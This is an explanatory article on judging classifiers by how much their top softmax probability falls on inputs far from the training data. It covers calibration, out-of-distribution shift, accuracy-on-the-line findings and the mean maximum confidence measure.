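# Judging a classifier far from its training data by how much its top predicted probability falls

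## What is a classifier's top probability, and what counts as far from the training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it then gives each new input a probability for every class. Evaluators usually judge it by accuracy, the share of inputs outside its training set that it labels correctly. They can also judge it by whether the largest class probability falls as inputs become less like anything in the training data. This criterion has no agreed name and did not originate in a single paper. It combines ideas from research on overconfident neural networks, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and whether predicted probabilities match how often predictions are right.

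### From logits to the top probability

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, and give it one photograph. The network passes the pixel values through its layers and produces a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, negative ones included. Suppose they come out as 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

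$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse. The classifier predicts "cat", and its top probability is 0.844. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls this number the confidence of the prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) calls it the maximum softmax probability.

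The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −10, −12 and −13 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so a picture that scores poorly for every class can get the same top probability as one that scores well for cat. The class probabilities must also sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". With three classes, the top probability cannot drop below one third, the value it takes when all the logits are equal.

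The scale of the logits strongly affects the top probability. Doubling all three logits raises it from 0.844 to 0.980, and halving them lowers it to 0.629, but the predicted class is still "cat" in both cases. Increasing only the cat logit from 4 to 5 raises the top probability from 0.844 to 0.936. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities that classifiers often produce to this fast growth of the exponential, and note that a softmax rarely gives equal probabilities even for inputs unrelated to the training data.

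### Inputs from a different source

Statisticians treat the training examples as random draws from a probability distribution over inputs and labels. Evaluators normally hold some draws out of training and test the classifier on them afterwards. These held-out examples are called in-distribution inputs because they come from the same distribution as the training set, though they are new to the classifier. Once in use, a classifier also receives inputs from other distributions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A change in the distribution is called a distribution shift, and an input from the new distribution is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

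Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the rule that links inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed. Photographs might become sketches, or a hospital might buy a different scanner, but the right labels are still among those the classifier learned. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced a widely used test of this, ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A sketch of a goldfish still has the correct label "goldfish", so the classifier's prediction can be scored as right or wrong. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studies shifts that arise in practice, including new mammography scanners and different staining protocols for tissue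 slides.

Other inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes. If a classifier of handwritten digits is given an image of a horse or of random noise, none of its ten answers is correct. Researchers call it semantic shift when new inputs come from classes absent in training, and Yang and colleagues hold that the model should then make no prediction. The two kinds of change are independent. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a vision system may be given its first image of a bicycle in good daylight, or images of familiar objects at night.

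Papers disagree on how much "OOD" covers. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any input from a distribution other than the training one, including a blurred photograph of a known class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a dog classifier ought to recognise it. The difference matters because a high top probability may be justified for a blurry dog but never for noise. The broader definition is simpler, since it depends only on where an input came from, but it requires a further distinction between OOD inputs that resemble the training data and those that do not.

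### How far is far?

A far input is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input so unlike the training data that the data give little or no reason to choose any class. For a classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses, an image of static is a far input. A wolf also belongs to none of those classes, but it is not a far input, because its resemblance to a dog gives the classifier some reason to choose "dog".

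Zhang and colleagues sort their test sets into near and far groups. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near group contains pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples. The far group contains digits, textures and scenery, which differ from the training photographs in both meaning and low-level statistics. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this division, so Zhang and colleagues group its test sets by how difficult they are for detection methods. Because "far" then partly means "easy to detect", citing that grouping as evidence that detectors do well on far inputs would be circular.

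Tian and colleagues measured distance without relying on a detector. They split the classes of CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, into ten groups by how close their names lie to the CIFAR-10 class names in a numerical model of word meaning. Detection difficulty on the images followed the same order. Distance can also grow within a single class. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, took handwritten sixes and pictures of cars and increased the rotation or noise step by step. The official label never changes, but with enough noise the car is no longer visible, so a shift that officially keeps the classes can effectively produce a far input.

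"Far" also has a purely geometric sense. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove their main result for inputs in which every number is multiplied by a factor that grows without limit. Real images can't be scaled this way indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use "far" to mean an unfamiliar set of images with pixel values in the normal range. A finding about one sense of "far" may not hold for the other.

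### Why the top probability need not be a real probability

A top probability of 0.844 looks like an 84.4% chance of being right. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities agree with how often its predictions are correct. In the standard example, which Guo and colleagues use, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 each gets 80 of them right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the top probability:

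$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The softmax formula turns any set of logits into positive numbers that sum to one, but it does not guarantee that they match the true frequencies. Training can push them away from those frequencies. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the photograph above really shows a cat, the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.02 without changing the predicted label. So a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by inflating its probabilities. Guo and colleagues offered this explanation for what they saw in the networks of 2017, but did not claim to have proved it. On CIFAR-100, the average top probability of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy,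 while that of an older five-layer design closely matched its accuracy.

However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models were underconfident on in-distribution inputs. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, and its probabilities differed from its observed accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the gap to 1.6 points. It never changes the predicted class, just as halving the logits left "cat" in first place. The top probability therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits.

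Calibration also holds only for the inputs on which someone measured it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misclassified only 1.69% of held-out digits. On images of random noise, its top probability averaged 91%, though none of those predictions could have been right because noise shows no digit. Results like this have led many researchers to object to the word "confidence". *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of published warnings against reading softmax outputs as confidence.

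One difficulty is that two different situations call for a low top probability. Pearce and colleagues illustrate them with a digit classifier. The first is an ambiguous input, such as a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. The training data contain ones and sevens that look alike, so the network can learn from them to split its probability between the two. The second is an input far from the training data, such as a picture of clothing. It contains no digit, and the network has had no examples from which to learn what to do with it. According to Pearce and colleagues, a softmax layer by itself can handle the scrawl but has no mechanism that lowers the probability far from the data. Whether the layers beneath it make up for this has to be tested by experiment.

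### Why the probability ought to fall

Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier: it "should know when it does not know". Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, wrote the idea as a formula, which mixes the classifier's ordinary answer with an even split over the $K$ classes:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in}) \, p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K} \, p(\text{out} \mid x)$$

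The weight $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that the input comes from the training distribution, and $p(\text{out} \mid x)$ is $1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)$. For the cat photograph, the top probability falls from 0.844 to 0.589 when the weight is 0.5, to 0.384 when the weight is 0.1, and to one third when the weight is zero.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, reach the same mixture by a worst-case argument, which explains the even split. Outside the training data the classifier has no information about which class is right, so they suppose that an opponent picks the true class after seeing the probabilities. The classifier's penalty is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). With probabilities of 0.844, 0.114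 and 0.042, the penalty is 0.04 if the opponent picks cat and 1.64 if the opponent picks horse. With equal thirds it is 0.67 whichever class the opponent picks, and every other choice of probabilities has a higher worst-case penalty.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming that opponent is pessimistic. Their argument also assumes that the classes differ sharply in meaning. If a classifier has a class for trucks and the input is a pickup truck, it is reasonable to favor "truck" somewhat, and giving every class equal probability would discard information.

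Someone guessing which animal appears in a photograph sealed in an envelope can rely only on how common each animal is. If cats, dogs and horses are equally common, each gets a probability of one third. If 90% of the training photographs show cats, cat gets 0.9, and a top probability of 0.9 on pure noise would not be a sign of overconfidence. Kang and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the average training loss when the input is ignored. It matches an even split only when the classes are balanced, so the level to which a top probability should fall depends on the training labels as well as the number of classes.

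Ordinary training does nothing to make the top probability fall far from the training data, because every training example belongs to some class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A cat-dog classifier has learned whatever features separate cats from dogs, and if an airplane happens to have those features, the classifier may label it with high confidence. They conclude that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on its own classes to identify inputs from outside them. This is an objection to relying on the fall, but there is still reason to want one, because the airplane gives no grounds for answering "cat".

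An evaluator can therefore check whether a classifier's labels are right or whether its top probability falls. Checking the labels requires inputs that have a right label, such as held-out photographs or sketches of the same classes. Checking for a fall requires only a comparison of top probabilities, so the inputs can also be noise, or a horse shown to a digit classifier. Even on the same inputs, two classifiers can be equally accurate but differ in how sure they are. If one classifier's logits are always twice another's, the two assign identical labels and have identical accuracy on every test set, but where one gives the cat a probability of 0.844, the other gives it 0.980.

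## Why can accuracy be a poor guide to reliability on far inputs?

Held-out accuracy is an average over inputs from the training distribution, and far inputs by definition come from outside it. Shifted accuracy measures performance on one other distribution at a time, and only when each input has a correct label. An evaluator who relies on either number can therefore misjudge how reliable the classifier is on far inputs.

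### Agreement on the data, disagreement beyond it

Take a classifier whose input is a single number, $x$. Every example of class A lies between −2 and −1, and every example of class B lies between 1 and 2. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits, and the probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Here are two possible rules for the gap:

$$g_1(x) = 2x \qquad\qquad g_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } |x| \le 2 \\ 8/x & \text{if } |x| > 2 \end{cases}$$

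Both rules choose B for every positive $x$, with these top probabilities:

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability with $g_1$ | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |
| Top probability with $g_2$ | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.599 |

The two rules are identical on the data, so they have the same held-out accuracy (100%) and the same loss, and more data from the same source would not distinguish them. Far from the data, the first rule's top probability approaches 1 and the second's approaches one half. A third rule that switched its answer to A for every $x$ above 5 would also score 100% on held-out data. In practice, researchers have trained networks with nearly equal test error but very different top probabilities on noise.

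Statistical theory offers little help here. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the guarantee for a classifier $f$ that moves from a distribution $D$ to another distribution $D'$:

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

The distance $d$ can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. If all the new inputs in the example lie above 4, the distance is 1, so the guarantee allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

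Miller and colleagues found that training does not always make networks with equal held-out accuracy behave alike on other data. They used Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of small images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, in which the classifier has to decide whether each image contains a tumour. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, and training on heavily altered copies of the images only reduced it. Moving to a hospital with different stains and scanners is still a much smaller change than moving to pictures of static.

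### Inputs with no right answer

Every digit classifier has zero accuracy on images of horses, whether its top probability is 0.11 or 0.99, so accuracy cannot show which classifier is more reliable on them. An engineer could add an eleventh class, "not a digit", and count how often the classifier uses it correctly, but would have to choose examples to represent everything that is not a digit. The measured accuracy would hold only for inputs like those examples.

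Held-out accuracy might still be useful if more accurate classifiers were also better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random out-of-distribution input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The score can be the top probability or a number computed from the network's inner layers. Earlier studies found that AUROC rises with held-out accuracy, but many of them compared networks of different designs and sizes, which could affect both accuracy and AUROC.

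*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks that shared one design, the standard image network ResNet-50, but were trained on ImageNet by different methods. It tested 21 detection scores on eight sets of OOD images, from nature photographs to handwritten digits. Averaged over scores and image sets, AUROC had almost no overall correlation with accuracy (0.04 on a rank scale from −1 to 1). AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 training method (correlation 0.38), and to decline slightly above that (−0.08). Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending training images, narrowed the range of the largest logits and made familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

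Most of the less accurate models had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs, so the rise may be due more to that training than to accuracy itself. The average also combines scores that behave differently. The rise was steep for the top probability, so a very inaccurate classifier is likely to be bad at this task too. But among competitive models, an engineer has no reason to expect the most accurate one to be the best detector.

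### Errors at 0.35 and errors at 0.99

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses labels a sketch of a horse "cat". One version of it gives probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.32 for horse. Another gives 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. Accuracy counts one error in each case, but a user who has a person check every prediction with a top probability below 0.5 would catch the first error and act on the second. Cross-entropy does differ, at 1.14 for the first and 5.30 for the second, but an evaluator needs the right label to compute it, and most far inputs have none.

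How much accuracy leaves out depends on how closely other measures track it. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) adapted more than 31,000 image networks to new tasks and looked for a few underlying factors that would explain the variation in their scores. On in-distribution data, error rate and cross-entropy shared one factor, so cross-entropy added little information. Calibration error had its own factor and was largely independent of error rate, so the accuracy of one of these networks is a poor guide to whether its probabilities can be trusted.

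Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy does not measure robustness. They imagine three classifiers for a task with two labels, 0 and 1. The perfect classifier always gives the right label, the constant classifier always answers 0, and the random classifier gives the right labels in shuffled order. Because the constant classifier's answer never changes, they count it as robust, like the perfect one. But its accuracy is the share of zeros in the test set. If half the labels are zeros, it scores 50%, the same as the random classifier. If a tenth are zeros, it scores 10%, while the random classifier scores about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) even though its answers have nothing to do with its inputs.

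Their alternative, Posterior Agreement, compares a classifier's output on each test input with its output on an altered copy. It needs no labels:

$$\text{PA} = \max_{\beta \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \left( K \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_i(k) \, q_i(k) \right)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs and $K$ the number of classes. The softmax probabilities for the original and the altered copy are $p_i$ and $q_i$, computed after multiplying all the logits by $\beta$. If the predicted class never changes between the two, the best $\beta$ is infinite. As $\beta$ grows, both probabilities approach 1 for the same class, and the measure approaches its maximum, $\log K$. If the predicted class often changes, a small $\beta$ works better because it flattens the probabilities and reduces the penalty for each mismatch. With two classes and the same logit gap for every input, the measure is 0.69 when all the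 predictions agree, 0.37 when 90% agree and 0 when half agree.

Carvalho and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images altered with a common attack method. An undefended network stayed about as confident in its new, wrong answers as it had been in its right ones. This network looked fairly robust by the share of attacks that failed, but ranked low on Posterior Agreement. A well-defended network lowered its top probability on the images that fooled it and scored well on both measures.

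The three imaginary classifiers show that accuracy mixes how good the answers are with how much they change. Whether that disqualifies accuracy depends on the definition of robustness. Carvalho and colleagues start by requiring that a robustness measure react only to the shift and not to task performance, but many users would reject a definition under which a constant classifier gets a perfect score. Posterior Agreement doesn't reward a fall in top probability either. A classifier that answers "cat" at 0.99 both for a photograph and for the static that replaces it gets the maximum score. Because $\beta$ rescales all the logits, the classifier that gave the cat photograph 0.844 also gets the same score as its copy with doubled logits, which gave 0.980.

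### Shifted accuracy tends to follow held-out accuracy

Researchers built shifted test sets to find out how classifiers cope with new sources of data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a model may score higher on a shifted set only because it is a better classifier in general. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test set to 0.75 on the shifted one, and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model is 1 point more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5.

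They therefore defined effective robustness as shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that one would expect from the model's held-out accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - b(\text{acc}_{\text{held-out}}(f))$$

The baseline $b$ is a curve fitted to ordinary models. If ordinary models with a held-out accuracy of 0.80 typically reach 0.70 on the shifted set, and those with 0.90 typically reach 0.79, the first model has an effective robustness of +0.05 and the second −0.03.

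Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline to 78 standard ImageNet models and evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set, held-out accuracy explained nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy among the standard models ($r^2 = 1.00$). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, $r^2$ was 0.95. Most methods for making models robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts like these. Training on much more data sometimes helped, by up to about two percentage points, but one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the baseline.

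A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy on shifted data falls. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful method has to raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted data.

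In 2021 Miller and colleagues extended the pattern to more than 3,000 models and named it "accuracy on the line". They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its held-out accuracy, stretching both scales near 0 and 100%, and fitted a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for two replicas of the CIFAR-10 test set ($R^2$ of 0.995 and 0.997), and $R^2$ was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fell on the same line as modern networks. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. The exceptions included the Camelyon17 tissue images and some artificial distortions, notably added random noise. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, $R^2$ was 0.88 for networks first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that were not.

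If shifted accuracy always rose linearly with held-out accuracy, a shifted test would hardly change the ranking from a held-out test, though it would still show how much accuracy is lost. Wenzel and colleagues checked 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets and concluded that this linear relation is not the typical case. They found it on some pairs, such as clip art and sketches. On others, such as Camelyon17, networks with nearly the same held-out accuracy had very different shifted accuracy. On the rest, the two accuracies had no clear relation, or every network did badly on the shifted set regardless of its held-out accuracy. But higher held-out accuracy never went systematically with lower shifted accuracy, so they still advised engineers to maximise held-out accuracy.

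The pairs on which every network did badly are the most like far inputs. Accuracy on these pairs is near its minimum for all the networks, so it no longer distinguishes between them, even though correct labels exist.

### Shifts that the test sets leave out

A shifted test set may keep the coincidences that made the training task easy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could then miss patients who had not yet been treated. Researchers call this kind of link, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, a spurious correlation.

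Suppose that 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass, and that a classifier relies partly on the grass. If the shifted test set comes from another country where 95% of the cows also stand on grass, this reliance raises accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data, and models plotted by these two accuracies fall on a line. If the new cows stand on sand, the reliance lowers accuracy on the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a classifier's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a test set misspecified for this purpose if it doesn't meet the conditions. They audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, and found accuracy on the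 line in most of them. They recommend looking for data from abrupt real-world changes, such as a pandemic.

Accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data can also rise together over a whole test set while the trend is reversed in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. An optimiser then chose a subset of a given size to minimise the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They measured the final correlation on models that were not used to choose the subset.

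On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over all the images from a new location. On 1,000 of those images, about 16%, it was −0.77: models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse. Many of the chosen images showed half-hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training images. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower varied greatly in size:

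| Task | Shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photograph collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
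| Objects in four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest. The selected subsets still had a negative correlation, though a weaker one, when the models used to select them differed in design from the models used for testing. These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are an accident of the particular models, but they don't show that a hospital would ever naturally receive such a selection of images.

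They also chose the images that lay farthest from the training images, using distances from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Accuracy on these images usually rose with held-out accuracy. The trend reversed when the link between features and labels changed, and distance did not reveal that change. A picture of a cow on sand may closely resemble the training images and still get a confident wrong label. A test that checks for lower top probabilities on distant inputs could therefore miss such failures, just as accuracy on those inputs could.

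Label errors can reverse the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy, without any search for special subsets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, then flipped some of the labels. They trained small networks until these reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link to colour. Held-out and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but when many were, shifted accuracy fell as held-out accuracy rose. They found the same reversal in an experiment with more than 400 larger networks on satellite images. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker than with clean labels.

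Their explanation is that memorising wrong labels makes a network more sensitive to features that have nothing to do with the class, and a shift can change those features. For a linear classifier they proved that, under certain conditions, a shift flips a positive prediction with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{m \, (\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

$m$ is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, and $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. On average, the shift pushes against those weights with strength $\gamma$, and its spread is $\sigma$. $C$ is the highest score that any input gets before the shift. If $C$ is 5 and $\tau$, $M$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are all 1, the bound is 0.71 for ten irrelevant features and 0.996 for twenty. More data does not fix the problem, because a larger training set with the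 same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In the paper's linear experiments with noisy labels, adding data raised held-out accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

A test set that was far from older training data may also be close to newer training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that test sets from the ImageNet period, such as collections of sketches, differed in style from everything in the training set. Datasets gathered from the web contain many styles, so a network trained on them may already have seen plenty of sketches. High accuracy on sketches is then closer to accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation to new domains.

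### What only labels can measure

Most of these objections are reasons to build better shifted test sets, not to abandon accuracy. Where labels exist, shifted accuracy directly measures how often a classifier is right on the new inputs, and predicted probabilities can't replace it. A classifier might give every sketch of a cat, dog or horse a top probability of 0.4 and label nearly all of them correctly or nearly all of them wrongly, and an evaluator needs the labels to know which. Researchers try to predict shifted accuracy from the probabilities alone, but they have to check their predictions against labelled data.

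Accuracy is also a good predictor of errors on shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues compared measures that an engineer can compute without such data, including calibration error and accuracy on artificially distorted images, and found that the ordinary held-out error rate best predicted errors on the shifted sets.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compares the output of an outlier detector with the accuracy of several classifiers on radar images. In one collection, the detector flagged most of the images as outliers, yet the classifiers still labelled them accurately. In another, taken from a steeper angle, it again flagged a large share and accuracy did drop, but the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The detector used the networks' internal representations rather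 than the top predicted probability, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, without labels, an evaluator could not have known that the classifiers were correctly classifying the flagged images in the first collection.

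## How is the fall in top probability measured?

Evaluators measure the fall by comparing a classifier's average top probability on familiar inputs with its average on inputs far from the training data. The result depends on which far inputs they choose and how low they decide the top probability should go.

### Where the measure came from

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a search program to find images to which a classifier would assign as high a probability as possible for each class. The program altered images at random and kept an altered image whenever the classifier gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image. In fewer than 50 rounds, the program found images for every digit from 0 to 9 that looked nothing like digits, but that a digit classifier labelled with a probability of at least 99.99%. Such pictures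 became known as fooling images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that meaningless images that a classifier labels confidently can be found without a search. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. One neural network made this error on 98.35% of the images, and its top probability on those images averaged 92.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, made no errors.

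Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the RBF network on digits they had slightly altered to mislead it. It mislabelled 55.4% of them, but it gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% for its answers on unaltered digits. An RBF network of this kind can give every class a probability near zero, whereas the top probability from a softmax over ten classes is always at least 10%. They regarded the drop in probability as the correct response to inputs that a model cannot handle, though they noted that RBF networks generalise poorly.

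In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel listed the average top probability on unfamiliar inputs beside their detection results. From about 2019, researchers reported it as the mean maximum confidence (MMC), the name Hein and colleagues used in their tables.

### From single inputs to the fall

For an input $x$, the top probability is the largest of the $K$ class probabilities:

$$c(x) = \max_{k} \; p_k(x)$$

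The MMC of a set $D$ of $n$ inputs is the average of these values, and the fall is the difference between two MMCs:

$$\text{MMC}(D) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{fall} = \text{MMC}(D_{\text{in}}) - \text{MMC}(D_{\text{out}})$$

A classifier's mean maximal confidence (MMC) on a set of inputs is the average of its top predicted probabilities. The fall is the MMC on $D_{\text{in}}$, which contains held-out inputs from the training distribution, minus the MMC on $D_{\text{out}}$, which contains out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For example, if three held-out photographs get top probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, and three noise images get 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, the MMCs are 0.95 and 0.40 and the fall is 0.55. A negative fall means the classifier is, on average, more confident on the OOD inputs.

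Some shifts come in degrees, such as the amount of noise added to a photograph. An evaluator can then make a set $D_s$ for each amount of shift $s$ and plot the curve

$$m(s) = \text{MMC}(D_s)$$

The fall at $s$ is $m(0) - m(s)$. Measuring it at a single $s$ can miss changes elsewhere on the curve. If the MMC goes from 0.95 without noise to 0.60 under moderate noise and back up to 0.90 under heavy noise, an evaluator who tested only heavy noise would find a fall of 0.05 and miss the fall of 0.35 under moderate noise.

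The sets along the curve should have a similar mix of classes, because MMC is an average over a dataset. If a classifier usually gives higher top probabilities for cars than for cats, a set with more cars has a higher MMC at any given level of shift. Kang and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure, which is also an average.

### How low the top probability should go

The floor is the lowest value one would expect the top probability to reach. With $K$ equally common classes, it is $1/K$. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applies this standard to text classifiers.

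With unequal classes, the floor is the largest probability in the optimal constant solution (OCS), which follows from the training loss. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data, a classifier that gives every input the same probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$ has an average cross-entropy of

$$L(q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \log q_k$$

The loss is smallest when each predicted probability $q_k$ equals $\pi_k$, the share of training examples in class $k$. If the training photographs are 90% cats, 5% dogs and 5% horses, the loss is 0.39 when the classifier predicts those proportions for every photograph and 1.10 when it gives each class a probability of one third. The floor for the top probability is therefore 0.9.

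In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) define a good classifier as one that gives the true class probabilities inside the region that the training data cover and the class shares outside it. They also tested whether people behave this way. Each participant saw 100 points from two equally common classes inside a square, then judged how likely a new point was to belong to one of the classes. For new points well outside the square, the average answer of 126 participants was close to 0.5.

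Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train classifiers to spread their probability evenly over the classes on unfamiliar inputs. They mention class shares as an alternative for unbalanced data, but found that the even split worked well enough on their datasets. Class shares are a sensible target if the classifier will be used on inputs with roughly the same mix of classes as the training data. Without a reason to expect that, the worst-case argument of Liu and colleagues supports the even split.

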